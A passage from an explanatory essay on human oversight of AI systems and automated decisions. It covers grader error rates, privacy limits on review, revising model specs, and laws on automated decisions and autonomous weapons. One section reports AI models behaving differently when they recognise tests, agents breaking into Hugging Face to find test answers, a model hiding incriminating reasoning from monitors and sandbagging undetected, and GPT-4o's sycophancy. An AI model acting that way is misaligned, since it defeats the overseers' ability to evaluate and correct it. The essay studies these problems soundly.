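A second grader could reduce that work. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 81 bad conversations and 16 good ones would remain flagged, so about 84 per cent of the flags would be right. But two models from the same company probably share many of their mistakes. Neither grader would catch the ten bad conversations that the first one missed, and people would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Planting known bad conversations takes much less work and also measures what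 a grader misses.

Flags are also a poor measure of how common a failure is. In the example, the flag rate is about 41 times the true rate. Supervisors can subtract the expected false alarms, but they have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If their tests had put it at 0.38 per cent when it was really 0.40, they would estimate three times as many failures as there were. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) warns against assuming that a grader's calibration on test data carries over to real use.

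This uncertainty affects the figures on beliefs. If the grader wrongly rated 0.05 per cent of conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the reported 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the grader's ratings were within one level of a person's, but that test is too coarse to rule out such a small error. The screening model discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the figures too low. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates. The difference between the figures for relationships and software is large enough to be more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

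The wording of a grader's question can also create false alarms. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that a grader asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. It recommends always offering an answer such as "nothing notable".

### Who may look at the conversations

People can catch a grader's mistakes by reading the conversations it flagged, but privacy limits this step of the cycle because users may have written about an illness or a divorce. In the study of Claude's values, no researcher could read the conversations. In the study of personal guidance, staff checked some of the grader's decisions, but only on conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* suggests testing graders on invented conversations and outside datasets, so that nobody has to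 read users' conversations routinely.

It also limits who outside the company can check its claims. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic ran studies designed by METR and by groups at Stanford and Oxford, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only counts and summaries of groups of similar conversations. They could publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that would help people misuse Claude.

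Anthropic withheld or edited summaries covering between 3 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations, partly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. That is a sensible reason, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations could easily fall within that share. The company also had the final say on what to share. The pilot gives outsiders much more information than they had before, but less than an accident investigator would get from the original logs.

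### Systems that recognise a test

Observation comes too late for the first users of a faulty model, so developers also need tests before release. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real conversations but never in a test it recognises. After 30,000 clean tests, its developers would think the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, and more tests of the same kind would strengthen this mistaken belief. A random sample of 30,000 real conversations would contain about 30 failures.

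Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real conversations can show whether the tests are misleading. A model that knows it is being tested may also behave worse than usual, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers apparently did.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. Anthropic reuses old conversations, and OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. Developers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. It also reports that Astra, when pushed to evade the monitors, could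 deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

### Revising the written rules

Supervisors need a standard to judge whether a model's behaviour is a fault. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how the companies' models should behave. When supervisors find something wrong, they have to work out whether the model broke the rules or the rules need to change.

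Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Rewriting that section would not have fixed the problem, so OpenAI had to change the model and its tests.

In other cases, no rule covers the behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared 309,815 conversations from May 2026, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. It controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, and found that Claude emphasised warmth most in Hindi and Arabic and rigour most in English and Russian. Two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of its quality.

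The differences were small compared with the variation between individual conversations. The Decoder noted that the study's four scales captured only about 15 per cent of the remaining variation, and that one of the Claude models under study had labelled the values. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not choose these differences. The constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages, and the company doesn't yet know how much variation is desirable. More measurement won't settle that, because Hindi speakers may want a gentler adviser or may feel poorly served by one.

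Once developers have decided on a rule, they have to train the model to follow it. In the work on relationship advice, Claude wrote two answers to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Revising a passage of the constitution would change what such training rewards, but how it changes would depend on how the grading model interprets the new wording. Developers therefore have to check that people interpret it the same way, and then sample the model's behaviour again.

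Companies write these documents, but other people can influence how a model applies them. OpenAI's expert testers judge each model against the Model Spec, and users' ratings have helped teach its models how to apply the principles. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, so that the behaviour would reflect cultural values around the world. Researchers have also trained a language model on the public's views about how it should behave.

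These routes don't give everyone an equal voice. Volunteers for early trials and people who rate answers may differ from other users, and Carroll and colleagues showed why someone's approval is a doubtful guide once the system has influenced what she wants. People who don't use the system have even less say, although its advice can affect them. If Claude tells a user that her husband is manipulative after hearing only her account, he has no way to rate that answer. To include people in his position, a company could ask a random sample of the public to judge similar invented conversations before it revises the rules.

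## Laws on human oversight, and reasons for it other than accuracy

If Claude calls a husband manipulative based only on his wife's account, he could fairly object that nobody asked for his side, even if the description is accurate. The calculations of whether human review is worthwhile leave out such objections because they count only prevented errors as a benefit. Many laws on automated decisions rest partly on these objections, so they would still have a purpose if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

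In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine kinds of role that a person might have in an automated decision. The person may be there to correct errors, take responsibility, give reasons, protect the dignity of whoever the decision affects, slow the process down, or just keep a job. They advise lawmakers to specify the intended role. For instance, a reviewer whose role is to slow the process down should take her time, but one who must step in during an emergency has to act quickly.

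### Someone to answer for the decision

A court can order an official to explain a decision, and her employer can discipline her for making it carelessly, but neither can do this to software. Someone who loses her income through a wrong decision may reasonably want a person to answer for it, even if the software rarely makes mistakes.

But a person can be accountable for a system without making each of its decisions. The head of an agency chooses the software, decides how to test it and can switch it off. The Robodebt inquiry held a government to account for debts it had raised mostly without a human decision-maker.

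Accountability is therefore a strong reason to name a person with power over the whole system. It is a reason to involve a person in each decision only if she has the time, information and authority to refuse, because otherwise she is held responsible for a choice she didn't really make.

### A chance to be heard

A claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital wants someone to consider her explanation, but software with fixed criteria may be unable to take it into account. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes the underlying principle that government decisions should respond to a person's circumstances. Some scholars hold that this requires human judgement whenever a decision depends on ethics or context.

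*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) calls the main reply the Better Decision Argument. It holds that people can also be biased, inattentive or disrespectful, so an agency owes the claimant a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Software could also ask for the claimant's explanation and take it into account. Even if a person hears the claimant, AI can do other parts of the work. In Nevada, for example, a referee hears the appeal before the AI drafts a ruling.

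The reply succeeds only if a hearing matters solely because it brings out facts. If a hearing also matters because another person listens to the claimant and takes them seriously, greater accuracy can't replace that. But the claimant gets this benefit only if the official listens, and signing a refusal without reading the explanation doesn't provide it.

Defenders of human decisions also say that a person can explain herself and modern AI can't. They want the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the decision, not just a plausible justification. Cox doubts that judges meet this standard. Suppose a judge thinks one reading of the law is probably right but isn't sure, so she chooses a ruling that would do little harm if she were wrong. Her written opinion may defend the ruling as correct and leave out her doubt. Her reasons were good, but the explanation doesn't match them. Cox concludes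 that the demand for matching explanations gives us no reason to prefer even a well-behaved human judge to an AI.

### Choices with no best answer

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that machines need human input when they face hard choices, by which she means choices between options that are "on a par". We can compare such options, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. A choice between careers in law and graphic design might be an example. If the two were equally good, an extra $100 a year for lawyers would make law better. For most people torn between them it wouldn't, so the two aren't equally good.

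Chang thinks a coin toss is acceptable when a person is uncertain which option is better or can't compare them at all. She thinks it isn't acceptable for a hard choice, unless some outside consideration such as saving time justifies it. In other work, she argues that people can settle a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a reason they didn't have before. She wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices, but she doesn't want to ban machines from deciding other things for us and doubts that such a ban could work.

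An agency might reply that it should settle these trade-offs once, in a public rule, so that two claimants in the same position get the same result. If each official committed to a different option, the outcome would depend on which official handled the case. Chang's argument is stronger for choices about someone's own life, where the person who will live with the result should make the commitment and a reviewer can't make it for them.

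People can also know all the facts and still be unsure what is right, which philosophers call normative uncertainty. According to Cox, the Better Decision Argument depends on our knowing what "better" means, or being able to just pick a meaning and build it into the machine. But picking the likelier view can ignore how much is at stake if it is wrong. Suppose an office is 60 per cent confident that stopping a claimant's payments during a fraud inquiry is slightly better than continuing them (+1), and 40 per cent confident that it is a serious wrong (−50). Software built on the likelier view would stop the payments. Weighing both views gives stopping them a value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 50, or −19.4, so the office should keep paying. This calculation works only if the two views share a scale, which philosophers dispute.

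Chang, who compares uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, is more willing than Cox to accept picking. Her view seems right if we know nothing about either option, but not if we know that one mistake would be far worse than the other. Cox's objection applies to machines with a fixed objective, and equally to an official who never doubts her own moral views. It doesn't rule out a machine that takes several moral views into account.

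### What people say they want

Green cites two 2018 studies, by Binns and colleagues and by Lee, as evidence that people consider algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. The studies appeared before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed since.

Green also mentions public protests, with signs such as "Families over Algorithms". The protests show that people feel strongly, but not why. Protesters may object to an algorithm's mistakes, to having had no say, or to their own results.

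To separate these, researchers could tell people the error rates of a human and a machine, vary only which of them decides, and ask for a preference before anyone knows the outcome. The most important thing to measure is how much accuracy people would give up. If officials get 3 per cent of cases wrong and a machine gets 2 per cent wrong, keeping the officials means 100 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. People who still prefer the officials after hearing this have a reason other than accuracy, while those who change their minds had mainly doubted the machine's accuracy.

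### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but she can still give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

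The law therefore protects her chance to be heard, but she may have to wait until after the decision to use it. Green objects that this puts the burden of challenging a decision on the people it has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to pursue it.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to escape it by having an employee click "approve". European guidance on the GDPR therefore requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture".

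In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, and left a German court to consider whether national law allowed an exception. A bank employee who must sign every refusal is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but under this ruling the employee's signature alone doesn't take the score outside Article 22.

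Regulators still have to work out whether a reviewer has any influence on the decision. Some guidance suggests treating a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often, but even a perfect reviewer would nearly always agree with accurate software. Planting errors in the software's output would help distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

The US Department of Homeland Security has a similar internal rule, which prohibits staff from relying solely on AI output to make arrests, carry out searches or deny government benefits, among other things. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* (2026) reports that a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including its prohibitions. The officer must document the reasons and can't waive laws or government-wide policy. Whether the ban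 protects anyone will depend on how often the officer waives it.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in biometrics, law enforcement and employment. Developers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name.

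Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. It will be some time before anyone can measure whether Article 14 improves oversight.

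The article sets no minimum detection rate, so a developer could give a reviewer a clear screen and a working stop button even if the reviewer misses most errors. It is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks may work better than pairing people did in Skitka's flight experiment, where busy pairs caught no more errors than students working alone.

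### Human judgement over weapons

American policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, though people often say it does (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage" targets without further action by an operator. The official text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful.

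The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted on The Cove, an Australian Army website). A commander might do so by choosing where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own target. This anticipatory control can leave her off the loop for the strike itself. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials interpret "appropriate". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review process.

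A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, with the update still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. It noted that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The military could take people off the loop for such a weapon without altering it, just by changing a rule, as Nevada could with its drafted rulings.

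Companies can also set limits through contracts. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy that requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

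The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so "any lawful use" could include weapons that choose targets with nobody able to step in. The dispute is partly about who should decide where people are needed. The case for the department is that a government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. The case for Anthropic is that a developer may know better than its customer how its model fails, and that a contract gives protection the government can't remove by rewriting its own policy.

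Supervision after deployment is uncertain too. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. That is worrying, although ten projects can't represent more than 300 and some were at an early stage. A 2021 memo on responsible AI encourages continuous monitoring but isn't binding, and the office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

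### A study of 41 oversight policies

Green wanted to know whether rules like these rest on evidence that people can do what the rules require. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk score, used in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted the documents by the principle each one stressed.

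| Principle | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No important decision should be "solely" automated | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | Token human involvement can be enough to avoid the rule |
| People should keep their discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's documents on its child welfare score | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Human input should be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines the term precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

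Those usual ingredients are the power to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. Green argues that officials often already have the power to disagree but use it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and that automation bias persists after training.

Green thinks the rules also give false assurance. A promise of human review can make a poor algorithm look acceptable when the agency should improve it or stop using it. His main example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed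 to change any is useless.

Agencies can also promote an algorithm as objective while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

The evidence on people's performance is more mixed than Green suggests. He mentions that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, but treats this as an exception. The later results from Dane County also count against his argument, because following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge. His claim about false assurance rests on argument and examples. He didn't measure whether agencies with oversight rules adopt worse algorithms than agencies without them, and the 41 documents don't show how officials behave.

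Green doesn't propose removing people and letting the algorithms decide. He would make an agency justify its plans in two stages:

1. It explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and gives evidence that the planned form of human oversight works.
2. It publishes this justification, and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Nevada could have supplied the evidence for the first stage by planting errors in drafts of old appeals and publishing the share that its referees caught. This would have taken the referees some weeks. The second stage is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because the public may approve a bad system or reject a good one. It is meant to make the agency's leaders answer for their choice before anyone gets hurt.

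### The case for keeping the rules

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it called human oversight "strictly necessary" for reducing the risks of AI. Kandikatla and Radeljić also support human oversight, but would match it to the level of risk. They would put a person on the loop for low-risk systems and in the loop where real-time judgement can prevent harm, and would always keep people in command of the most sensitive uses. They accept that review causes delay and that a person may become a scapegoat, but argue that this approach limits both problems.

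This is a sensible way to divide reviewers' time, but it assumes that the reviewers succeed. One of their examples is software that screens photographs of the retina, where they recommend that a physician review the findings to avoid false positives. A physician who looked only at the flagged cases would never see the patients the software had wrongly cleared.

A better defence is that a weak check can be worth keeping until an agency has something stronger. Oversight can also improve. Green points to experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. A rule that requires a human reviewer gives agencies a reason to look for such methods, but only if somebody measures the results. Green and defenders of the present rules could agree on this, but they differ about what an agency should do while the evidence is missing.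 Green would have it wait, while the defenders would let it go ahead with a reviewer. Waiting is safer if the algorithm is worse than the officials it assists, but it delays better decisions if the algorithm is better.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and the people who built it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

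Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer.

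The officers could have investigated more carefully, so they deserved some of the blame. But it wasn't their decision to use a system with that record in a city with a large Black population, when such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces. If 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, an officer who catches nine out of ten wrong matches still lets through about ten, along with the four correct ones. Most of the people he pursues will be innocent, even though he is doing his job well.

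Crootof and colleagues trace such failures to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who worries that software is inflexible adds a person and expects to get the strengths of both. But a person and a machine affect each other, and the pair can have faults that neither had alone. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people working with an AI made more mistakes than the AI did by itself.

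The three professors take no side on whether people or machines should make a given decision. They advise regulating the whole human-machine system, as governments do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Such rules cover the technology's design, the abilities of the people who run it and the organisation around them. For a self-driving test car, they could cover alerts, staffing and checks of the operator's attention, while a simpler law would only require someone at the wheel.

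### More human input, less clear responsibility

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that the law treats all human involvement too much alike. They describe human involvement using the oracle machine, a computer science term for a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source (here, a person) and continues with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. A program that asks for someone's preference and then ignores it has made no real query. They use this idea to distinguish three main arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner.

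| Arrangement | Real queries | What a driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the machine finish or stop it | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Help decide when to travel, where to stop and what kind of route to take |

These categories do not correspond to the distinction between gates and switches. A referee who can only accept or reject a draft ruling is a gate, but her role is still trivial monitoring because she can't change the ruling's content. "Trivial" describes her effect on the computation, not her importance. She may save someone's income by rejecting a wrongful refusal, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role.

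They think trivial monitoring doesn't meet the GDPR's or the AI Act's requirement for meaningful or effective oversight, and they favour involved interaction. Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. Twenty yes-or-no questions are also manageable, whereas a list of every combination of answers would have 1,048,576 entries.

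Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have stayed within the law by involving people in this way, though they recognise that prolonged interaction can cause fatigue and that many small contributions may barely change the result. Their suggestion is optimistic, because an employee who follows a score without thinking might also answer twenty questions without thinking.

More human involvement also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a harm. When a person makes one choice at the end, her contribution is clear, but how the machine arrived at the options is not. When she answers questions throughout, the record explains more of the process, but it may be impossible to tell whether her answers or the machine's steps caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility unavoidable.

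Their formal definitions don't prove this, and careful records could reduce the trade-off. If a system behaves the same way each time, investigators can change one recorded answer, run it again and see whether the harmful result disappears. Testing twenty answers this way takes twenty runs. The test won't always identify the cause, because several answers may have caused the harm only in combination, and a different early answer might have led the system to ask different questions later.

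The law can also assign responsibility without tracing the cause. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, and Parliament soon let victims of the disease recover the full amount from any one of those employers. A court or legislature could treat the developer of an AI system and the agency that uses it in the same way. An injured person then wouldn't have to prove which step went wrong, and the employee who responded to the system's prompts wouldn't have to bear the blame alone.
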